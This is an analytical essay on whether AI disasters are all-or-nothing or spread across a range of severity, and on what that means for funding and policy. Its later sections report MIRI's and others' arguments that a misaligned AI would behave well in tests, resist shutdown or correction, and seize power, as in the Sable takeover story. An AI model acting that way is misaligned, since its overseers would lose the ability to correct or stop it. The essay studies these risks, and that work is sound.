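# Research and Policy Priorities If AI Disasters Are All-or-Nothing or Spread Across a Range of Severity

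## What the two views of AI disaster severity say

The severity distribution of artificial intelligence (AI) harms describes how likely harms of each size are, from small losses to human extinction. People who study AI risk disagree about its shape. Those who hold the all-or-nothing view think it is bimodal, meaning that it has two peaks. They expect AI either to fail totally or to do no great harm, and think outcomes in between are unlikely. Those who hold the continuum view think AI harms come in all sizes, with many medium-sized disasters and total loss at most a rare extreme. The disagreement matters to governments, companies and charities because a society that expects a series of survivable disasters would prepare differently from one that expects a single irreversible disaster.

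Total failure means human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It is close to what philosophers call an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh follows Toby Ord in defining existential risk as the possibility of extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. This definition is slightly broader than total failure. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts a permanent totalitarian regime as existential, even though humans might well control it.

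A mid-scale disaster kills many people or does billions of dollars of damage, but society survives and can recover. A disaster is a total failure if society can never recover from it, whatever the death toll. A pandemic that killed ten million people would therefore be a mid-scale disaster, while a permanent AI takeover would be a total failure even if it killed nobody.

Surveys divide severity into finer levels. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds whose participants see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. On the study's five-level scale, "substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic"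 meant more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Mid-scale disasters cover the severe level and much of the catastrophic one. The catastrophic level has no upper limit, so it includes both a very bad pandemic and human extinction.

### A picture of each view

On the all-or-nothing view, a failure of alignment in superhuman AI has few stable outcomes between a minor loss and a catastrophe. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and superhuman AI outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Suppose a company builds such an AI and nobody notices that its alignment has failed. The system behaves well in tests but pursues some other goal when it has the chance. In one ending, engineers catch the fault while they can still switch the system off, and the company loses a product and some reputation. In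 the other, the system reaches the point of no return, where it has so much computing power, money and control over machinery that nobody can stop or correct it any longer, and people lose control of their future or die.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of posts on the forum LessWrong, Levin estimates the chances of different outcomes and calls the distribution bimodal. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant of humanity living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance of a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of it killing fewer than 1%. One of his reasons is that defences tend to fail suddenly. For example, hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until patients overwhelm them, and then deaths can jump more than tenfold. He also draws a comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about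 half kill everyone aboard, because only a narrow range of speeds and impact angles produces forces that kill around half the passengers.

Levin calls the subject highly speculative and the airliner comparison loose. His 63% covers both a world in which AI kills nobody and one with several AI-enabled pandemics, because one per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, roughly the toll of the Second World War. A person could therefore accept all three of his figures and still expect many mid-scale disasters.

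On the continuum view, AI disasters are a series of events with no single culprit. Over ten years, for example, a criminal gang might use an AI model to write malware that closes a region's hospitals for a week. A small group might use a model to help make a pathogen, causing an outbreak that kills tens of thousands before vaccines arrive. Faulty AI control software might black out several cities. The first two are misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, and the third is an accident. Each event does a different amount of harm, and people notice each one and change something afterwards. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two self-described sceptics of doom forecasts, gives the reasoning behind this view. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones much more than people admit, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Both writers say they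 have no special knowledge of AI.

Some events of autumn 2026 fit the lower and middle parts of that range. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that attackers were using AI to help them abuse trusted business workflows and trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). In October, researchers used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites, and some American and British government sites went offline for patching, according to Infobae's *Los bancos se blindaron contra hackers con IA* (2026). The same article reported that large American banks had begun planning for the aftermath of a big attack as well as trying to prevent one.

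At the end of that month, thieves took a far larger sum, $6.3 billion, from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months* gives the company's account. Someone posing as a project director contacted a Binance engineer through a job-hunting platform. After two rounds of fake interviews, the engineer was told to download an "assignment" containing malicious code. The hackers used the engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the machines of two engineers on the wallet team. Nine days later they reached the service that signs transactions and drained wallets for nearly four hours. The newspaper reports that no earlier cryptocurrency theft came close in size.

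The Binance theft qualifies as a mid-scale disaster by dollar losses, and it was recoverable. Binance promised to cover customers' losses and said it had already replenished 98% of the affected tokens. How much the theft counts as an AI disaster is debatable, since the AI tool was one part of an attack that began with a traditional confidence trick. The same doubt applies to other cases. *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) lists attacks on refrigeration systems in France that AI agents "may have" assisted.

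The record of smaller harms is much longer. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from a database at MIT, of which 567 involve malicious actors and 314 involve safety failures or limitations of the systems themselves. Each incident has severity ratings from 1 to 5, but these only rank the harms, so adding them up would not give a total loss. Such a record cannot settle the dispute between the two views, because people who hold the all-or-nothing view also expect modest harm from today's systems, and no database of past incidents could contain a total failure.

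### Shape, probability and pace

Public argument about AI risk often centres on a single number, p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several estimates. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, put it at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Some of these people use doom to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

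Even a precise p(doom) would leave the shape of the distribution open. Take three invented forecasters, each asked for the worst thing that AI will do this century:

| Forecaster | No great harm | Mid-scale disaster | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Carla | 38% | 2% | 60% |

Aisha and Carla both hold the all-or-nothing view, but Carla's p(doom) is six times Aisha's. Ben has the same p(doom) as Aisha but thinks a mid-scale disaster is twenty times as likely as she does. When asked for the chance of "an AI disaster" of any kind, Aisha says 12%, Ben 50% and Carla 62%. Ben and Carla therefore seem to agree, although they expect quite different things.

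The table records only the worst outcome in each forecaster's century, whereas an insurer or a hospital planner would count each event separately. Carla could expect a dozen mid-scale disasters before total failure and still write 2% in the middle column. Some of the disagreement between the two views comes from people counting different things.

The Delphi study has both problems. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The experts also gave sizeable probabilities to the "substantial" and "severe" levels of harm. This spread resembles the continuum view, but the published figures are panel averages, and experts who were each sure of a different size of disaster would produce a similar spread. Saeri and colleagues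 also warn against combining the 18 figures into a probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask the experts for that probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe also depend heavily on the death toll used to define it. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths and compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set it at 800 million, where estimates for 2030 fell between 0.01% and 0.35%. The threshold may not explain the whole gap between the results, because different people answered different questions. Still, two headlines about "catastrophe" may refer to very different levels of severity.

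One research team screened 3,184 documents and found 95 scenarios that end in extinction, irreversible collapse or a locked-in dystopia. The researchers stressed that the number of scenarios in each category does not indicate how likely those scenarios are, as RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ* reported.

How quickly AI systems become more capable is also a separate question from how severe AI disasters would be. People confuse the two because slow progress would seem to leave time for small failures and repairs, while a sudden leap would seem to leave none. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the connection. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an entry on the book's website, they write that their concerns "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow". They guess that machine intelligence has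 thresholds at which ability jumps, but say their argument would hold without them. They worry about the gap between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI too powerful to stop, which they think will remain however slowly AI advances.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story in which an AI called Sable, not very far beyond human ability, causes extinction. The book's website explains that the story tries to show Sable expanding in an especially slow and comprehensible way, compared with other plausible ways. The story isn't meant as a prediction. The book's *Resources for Part II* argues that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path to it, because many paths lead there.

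*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025. Its writers expect continuous but rapid progress, with a steep acceleration once AI systems automate AI research. They explain this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk with two critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. At the time of the essay, three of the scenario's writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of lecture slides, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

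Continuous progress and a continuum of harms are separate claims. Fast progress could also lead to a continuum of harms if criminals gained each new capability before hospitals and power companies had time to adjust.

### Positions in between

Few people hold either view in pure form. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, say alignment is not all-or-nothing, because an AI could in principle have some tolerance for error and still produce an excellent future if its makers knew what they were doing. But they argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time now gives no assurance of a future that is 95% good. Their position implies that alignment can come in degrees while outcomes still cluster at the extremes.

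Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die after a takeover. By takeover he means, roughly, that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power without gaining it through honoured deals with humans. He guesses that about half of the people alive would die in expectation and that extinction would be about 25% likely, since even a very slight motive to keep humans alive might spare many of them. Levin puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%. Both say their disagreement should change little about what anyone does. Greenblatt points out that humans would lose power either way, so by the test of recovery both are describing total failure. He also allows for mid-scale disasters, in which takeover attempts fail but kill many people.

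On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and recommend resilience, society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. They say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A mild median outcome is compatible with either a 1% or a 20% chance of total failure, so their description leaves open how likely the worst outcomes are. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they also accept that AI would not be a normal technology if systems matching top humans in all areas came into use within the next decade.

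Two further arguments on the continuum side make the two views harder to separate. Insurers call a distribution of losses heavy-tailed when rare, enormous losses dominate the expected total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could be heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the extremes. Harms would then come in every size, but the largest could still matter most. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" path to existential catastrophe, through one overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" path, on which smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover. On the accumulative path, total failure comes about through a series of mid-scale disasters.

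### The decisions at stake

Researchers have to choose whether to make current models safer by trial and error or to look for methods that would justify confidence in a far more powerful system before anyone runs it. AI companies decide whether to release systems in steps so they can learn from what goes wrong, and how much to spend on keeping criminals from misusing them. Governments decide whether to stockpile vaccines, protective equipment and spare parts for the electricity grid, and whether to rehearse for attacks that disable banks or hospitals. Legislators can require audits and incident reports, or go further and limit who may build the most capable systems. Philanthropic foundations and finance ministries have to divide a limited budget among all of these.

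## How the shape of the severity distribution changes what is worth funding

A funder with a fixed budget wants to know how much harm each measure would prevent, which depends heavily on the severity distribution. The example below shows how, using invented numbers rather than estimates of real risks.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of three equally priced measures. Alignment research would cut the chance of total failure by a tenth. A resilience programme of vaccine stockpiles and spare grid equipment would cut losses from mid-scale disasters by 30%. A general measure, perhaps better security at AI companies, would cut losses of every kind by 5%.

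In this example, the funder compares disasters by expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. People who hold the all-or-nothing view see a 5% chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people, or 400 million expected deaths, and expect another 100,000 deaths from smaller events. People who hold the continuum view give that disaster a 1 in 100,000 chance, or 80,000 expected deaths, and expect 7 million deaths from mid-scale disasters.

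| Expected deaths averted | If the all-or-nothing view is right | If the continuum view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 40 million | 0.008 million |
| Resilience programme | 0.03 million | 2.1 million |
| General measure | 20 million | 0.35 million |

A funder who is unsure which view is right can weight each column by the probability they give that view. If p is the probability they give the all-or-nothing view, alignment research averts 40p + 0.008(1 − p) million deaths and the resilience programme averts 0.03p + 2.1(1 − p) million. The two are equal when p is just under 5%. A funder who thought the continuum view 19 times as likely as the all-or-nothing view should still fund alignment research, because so many more lives are at stake if the all-or-nothing view is right.

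That conclusion assumes that alignment research cuts the risk by 10%. If it cuts the risk by only 0.1%, it averts 0.4 million deaths under the all-or-nothing view, and it beats the resilience programme only if the funder is more than about 85% confident in that view. A funder split evenly between the two views should prefer alignment research if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.5%.

Tractability, or how much of a problem extra money or effort would solve, therefore matters as much as severity. Nathan Barnard made this point in a comment on *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (2024), a forum post by the pseudonymous writer OscarD. OscarD replied that bigger risks are usually easier to reduce. AI may be an exception. Someone who thinks total failure is likely because nobody knows how to align superhuman AI should also expect another year of alignment research to achieve rather little.

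The general measure is never the best choice in the table, however likely the funder thinks each view is. But it achieves half of the best achievable result if the all-or-nothing view is right and about 17% if the continuum view is right. Alignment research achieves only 0.4% of the best result if the continuum view is right, and the resilience programme achieves less than 0.1% if the all-or-nothing view is right. A funder who fears wasting the whole budget might therefore accept the general measure, though one who can split the money has other options.

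If alignment research cuts the risk of total failure by only 0.1% and the general measure still cuts it by 5%, the general measure becomes the best of the three at any credence above about 8%. It would be odd, though, for a general measure to reduce that risk fifty times as much as research aimed directly at it. If the general measure cuts the risk by 0.05% instead, it is never the best choice.

The example also shows that the shape of the distribution doesn't settle priorities alone. If the continuum view's chance of total loss were about 1 in 380 instead of 1 in 100,000, alignment research that cuts the risk by a tenth would do as much good as the resilience programme, even if the continuum view were certainly right. A person could expect a mid-scale disaster every few years, give total loss a 1% chance, and still have reason to put alignment first. In a calculation like this one, Narayanan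 and Kapoor's case for resilience would depend partly on the probability of total loss, which they have not estimated.

### Why several catastrophes cannot be ranked one at a time

In the example, each measure does the same amount of good whatever else society pays for. That assumption is reasonable for a charity's grant, but it fails for programmes large enough to make a whole society noticeably poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) analyses such programmes. It measures the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert it, and the cost as the share they would actually have to give up through a permanent tax.

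Martin and Pindyck's simplest case has two catastrophes that will both happen on a known date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert either one, and averting one costs 35%, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But people would give up 60%, not 80%, to avert both. Once they have paid to avert one catastrophe, they are poorer and each further sacrifice hurts more. Averting the other is then worth 33% of what they have left, but still costs 35%. On their welfare scale, averting neither scores −5, averting both scores −4.73, and averting one scores −4.62, so society does best by averting only one, even though the two are identical.

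The general rule uses a number called risk aversion, written η (eta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It is 2 in the case above, and economists commonly use values from 2 to 5. For each catastrophe, let w be the share of consumption people would give up to avert it and τ (tau) the share they would have to give up. Martin and Pindyck convert these into a benefit B and a cost K, both measured in welfare:

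B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

Society should then avert whichever set of catastrophes gives the highest score on this formula:

score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Because benefits add while costs multiply, a government that starts with the best project and works down the list can choose the wrong set. Suppose one catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two smaller ones each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. If the government can avert only one, it should choose the large one, for a score of 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37. A government that started with the large one would miss the best option, which is to avert only the two smaller ones, for a score of 1.41.

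A long list of small catastrophes can crowd out a large one in the same way. Suppose that people would give up 1% of consumption to avert each small catastrophe, and that averting each one costs 0.5% of consumption, while averting the large one costs 5%. With η at 4, Martin and Pindyck's formula implies that averting the large catastrophe is worthwhile only if people would give up about 8.7% of consumption to avoid it, whereas anything above 5% would be enough if it were the only catastrophe. A government that holds the continuum view and already has many good projects against mid-scale disasters would need a stronger case before adding an expensive programme against the worst one. Similarly, a society that pays to avert a huge catastrophe should require larger benefits from its smaller projects.

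Two other results reduce this competition for money. The threat of other catastrophes makes people willing to pay more to avert any given one, because they expect to be poorer and so less able to absorb a loss. In the two-catastrophe case, people would give up 40% to avert one of them, but only 33% if it were the only threat. A policy that reduces several risks also has an advantage, because its benefits add up but society pays for it only once. Martin and Pindyck's example is a measure against nuclear terrorism that also prevents bioterrorism. This favours general measures somewhat more than the invented example did.

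Attitudes to risk can change which disasters are worth averting, even when everyone agrees on the severity distribution. Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to seven catastrophes, using figures they call speculative and largely illustrative. With risk aversion (η) at 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though all three pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The climate catastrophe is rare and very severe in their figures, and raising η from 2 to 4 increases what people would pay to avert it from 4.8% of consumption to 18%. For bioterrorism, the increase is only from 4.7% to 7.9%.

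These results apply mainly to disasters that society survives. When η is above 1, welfare falls to minus infinity as consumption falls to zero, so even a tiny chance of extinction would outweigh every other consideration. Martin and Pindyck keep welfare finite by assuming that extreme losses are rare enough. They also find that ordinary cost-benefit tests work well when projects are few and small relative to the economy. Those tests are therefore adequate for a foundation giving away a few million dollars, but not for a government considering whether to halt AI development or rebuild its power grid.

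### From deaths to the long-run future

*High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than a war that kills 99% of people. The death tolls would be similar, but killing everyone would also prevent all the lives that might have followed, perhaps for billions of years.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, proposed a rule of thumb for people who take that future into account. He called it maxipok, for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who followed it strictly would choose whatever most reduced the chance of existential catastrophe and ignore other ways of improving the future.

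Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi, argues against making it the sole priority. They split the long-run benefit of any action into two parts:

gain = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- x is the action, and b is a baseline in which the funder wastes the money.
- Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe if the funder takes action x or follows the baseline.
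- Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future in each case, provided that no existential catastrophe happens. A future with such a catastrophe counts as zero.

The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the gain from making it more likely that humanity avoids catastrophe. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is the gain from making the future better if it does. Maxipok is a good guide when the best actions get nearly all of their gain from the first term.

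In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi give an example where following the rule does harm. In the example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and there is a 1% chance that they will. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. If Kb is 1, then Kx is 0.95, Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1. The gain from avoiding extinction is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the change in the value of the future is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore brings a net loss of 0.04, or 4%, yet someone who followed maxipok would set it up. With these figures, the world government would be worth having only if the extinction risk exceeded 5%.

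### Is the value of the future all-or-nothing?

Maxipok would still be a good rule if cases like the world government never arose. MacAskill and Assadi trace the rule to an assumption they call Dichotomy. It holds that the value intelligent life from Earth adds to the universe is very strongly bimodal whatever anyone does, so nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. If people can also change the odds of catastrophe, and differences within each group of futures are tiny compared with the gap between the groups, then reducing existential risk is the only thing that makes much difference.

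Dichotomy is a claim about how good the whole future will be, whereas the all-or-nothing view, which it resembles, is about how severe AI disasters will be. Someone could expect dozens of mid-scale AI disasters and still accept Dichotomy if they thought civilisation would recover from each one and reach the same excellent future. They would fund resilience to save lives this century but see little long-run value in it. Someone else could expect AI either to kill everyone or to harm nobody, yet reject Dichotomy because, if humanity survived, it might build anything from a mediocre society to a superb one.

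OscarD sketches how other distributions of future value would change priorities. If terrible futures full of suffering are fairly likely, preventing them may matter more than preventing extinction. If good futures differ enormously in value, it may be best to turn a moderately good one into an astronomically good one. Preventing extinction comes first when terrible and astronomically good futures are both nearly impossible and the remaining good futures are similar in value.

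Forethought's paper considers three defences of Dichotomy. Bostrom himself suggested one, that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift over time towards the best possible course. A society that achieved even 1% of the possible value would then eventually achieve 90% or so. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. A defender could answer that very rich people soon run out of selfish uses for their wealth, so even a weak wish to do good would eventually direct most of their spending. But some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, have no natural limit. People who spend on moral causes can also be wrong about what is good, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

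Another defence of maxipok is that value has a ceiling. A hundred billion happy, free people living in peace already sounds close to as good as a future can get. If so, almost any decent future would be near the ceiling, and survival would be most of what mattered. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor, because a future of mass suffering could always be made worse by making it larger. Bad futures would therefore vary enormously in how bad they were. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, even a tiny chance that somebody would fill them with suffering could make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted that reasoning might favour extinction, the opposite of what maxipok requires.

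The best use of resources could also be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, in which case every future that missed it would be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence on this is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, which suggests that experiences may not differ that much. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

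They think Dichotomy fails even if the best uses are that much better, because different groups may divide up the future's resources. If a quarter of those resources went to people who used them in the best way, the future would have about a quarter of its possible value, and funders could influence that share. One counter-argument is that dividing the resources among a vast number of groups would average out their differences. The total value would then be hard to influence, and surviving until the division would again matter most.

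Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone unsure whether the future has two peaks or a smooth spread should average the two distributions, and the average has some probability in the middle. Forethought's paper concedes that this argument is too quick, because the best futures might be so much better in the two-peaked case that this case dominates the calculation. But by the same reasoning, ever more extreme guesses about how good the future could be would dominate the calculation, however unlikely they were.

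Some readers defend a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such a lock-in would itself be an existential catastrophe, so following maxipok would already include preventing it. This version allows for exceptions, such as a future split evenly between good and bad rulers. These readers also say that a rule of thumb should be compared with other rules of thumb, and that showing it to be wrong in some cases isn't enough to reject it. One possible advantage of maxipok is that rival governments might agree on avoiding the end of the world long before they agreed on which values to lock in.

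The weaker version, which only requires maxipok to give good answers most of the time, seems to better fit how funders would use it. Defenders of this version still have to show that moderate permanent losses, like the 5% loss in the world-government case, are rare.

### How long the effects last

Maxipok could still hold without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. Wars and dictatorships might matter greatly for a century and leave no trace after a million years. The same would be true of a mid-scale AI disaster, which by definition society recovers from. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument would support a narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation started by humans survives. People who followed that rule wouldn't fund alignment research, because an AI that killed every human could continue that civilisation.

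They also doubt that everything else will fade. They think this century is at least as likely to lock in some values, institutions or distribution of power as it is to bring extinction. An advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking them for changes. Groups that settled distant star systems might be able to defend them forever, so the first division of space could last. Earlier events could also have permanent effects by influencing what gets locked in. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to stay in power for good. A mid-scale disaster could therefore do long-run harm if people accepted emergency rule afterwards and never got rid of it.

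MacAskill and Assadi recommend that long-term funders work on any event where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include delaying irreversible decisions, requiring governments to renew major treaties at intervals, and keeping any one country or company from controlling advanced AI. They still consider reducing existential risk important. One reader of their summary objected that nobody knows how to reduce it, since the right course might be to slow AI development or to continue and solve alignment before someone reckless builds a dangerous system. The same problem of tractability affects MacAskill and Assadi's own proposals.

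The long-run value of preventing extinction also depends on what happens afterwards. *High risk, low reward* uses a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries' value, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. If r is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth that fraction of one century's value, so halving the risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

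People who think today's risk is high can still argue that reducing it has a huge benefit if they expect the danger to pass soon. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. The paper compares humanity to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

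The paper sets aside the argument that AI could itself end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Whether that argument is right affects how alignment research compares with other priorities. Someone who expects one dangerous transition to superhuman AI, followed by lasting safety, can claim an enormous long-run benefit from getting through it. That claim is much weaker if AI will keep creating new chances of extinction for centuries, because surviving the first would be less likely to secure the future.

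## The all-or-nothing view and the priorities that follow from it

The best-known case for the all-or-nothing view comes from Yudkowsky, Soares and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. MIRI spent years on the technical problem of alignment, but in 2024 it announced that it would put policy work and public communication first, to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide.

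### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. Before, no AI could kill everyone or resist its developers' corrections, so researchers can run tests, get things wrong and try again. After, an AI or a group of AIs could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align the system Before in a way that still holds After. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, explains why they think tests in the first period are poor evidence about the second.

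Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom somebody wants to make dictator of a country. A trial as mock dictator of a small town wouldn't show much, because the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up or refuse him the job. Bob can only order the army to intimidate parliament once he has an army. Similarly, an AI that has no chance of taking over may behave well for reasons that stop applying once it could take over.

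Researchers could try to fake the conditions, perhaps by convincing a weak AI that it controls a weapon and training it not to use the weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for this differs from one that has built a real weapon or escape route and understands it in detail. Researchers could instead try to read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with real power. But the prediction would rest on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable, and the first full test of that theory would come when a mistake would be fatal. Setting several superhuman AIs to police one another would also have to work the first time.

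The supplement compares this with relying on Newton's physics. Suppose aliens had offered Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threatened to destroy the planet if the delivery failed. Newtonian physicists' plan would have failed despite their huge record of successful predictions, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator would have refused permission on that evidence. This is partly why they have little hope that an international coalition could build superhuman AI safely, and why they want the world to back away from it altogether.

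Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of landing on Mars, whose conditions engineers can only approximate beforehand. Some landings work, but the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its designers hadn't perfectly anticipated the conditions it would meet. Yudkowsky and Soares say first-time successes depend on robust tools and strong predictive theories, which AI researchers lack.

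The argument also depends on developers being unable to repair a failure afterwards. MIRI's *The Problem*, a long statement of the institute's case, argues that an AI able to complete long, complicated projects would have to pursue its goals as persistently as the chess program Stockfish, which pursues a win whatever its opponent does. For almost any goal, the AI is more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it would act to prevent both. Resistance from a weak system would be only a nuisance, but MIRI expects people to lose to a superhuman one, which it pictures as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed.

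### Why a mostly aligned AI might not produce a mostly good future

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that an AI with nearly right goals would produce a nearly right future, because developers can only measure good behaviour while the AI has no chance to take over.

MIRI uses human evolution to illustrate the problem. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, which helped give people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led them to nourishing food until they learned to make junk food, which satisfied the same taste. MIRI expects training to leave AIs with similar stand-ins for the goals developers wanted. The stand-ins would produce the right behaviour in tests but very different behaviour once an AI could invent technology and reshape its surroundings. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more energy, materials and control. People need the same resources and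 might build a rival AI.

A takeover in which the AI spared many people, as Greenblatt thinks possible, would still be a total failure. It would be a bigger problem for the partial-alignment claim if an AI's imperfect goals included a reliable willingness to accept correction, since its developers could then fix its other goals. MIRI thinks such willingness is unlikely for the same reason it expects AIs to resist being switched off.

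### The Sable story and gradual progress

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Sable story to show that an AI could be extremely dangerous without rapidly becoming superintelligent. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model, and sets it a large collection of maths problems. Sable can reason in raw numbers instead of human language. Today's most powerful models lack this ability, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes on a video version of the story. Sable develops its own goals. Later, a global pandemic in several waves gives people a reason to hand more power to AI, so Sable gains much of its power from its position in society.

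Some reviewers think the argument needs a sudden leap anyway. Clara Collier argues that the scenario makes no sense unless the first AI of human-level generality differs radically from the systems before it. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects that the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold. He adds that it treats AI help with alignment research as all-or-nothing, because it assumes the AI will be either too weak to contribute much or too dangerous to trust.

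In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human society pulled away from chimpanzee society slowly at first, but the gap in their abilities is now enormous. However smoothly AI improves, there would still be a first time it could defeat humanity. Gradual progress would make that first time safer if the systems just before it were similar enough for developers to learn what they needed to know from them. Prosaic and first-attempt researchers mainly disagree about whether those systems would be similar enough.

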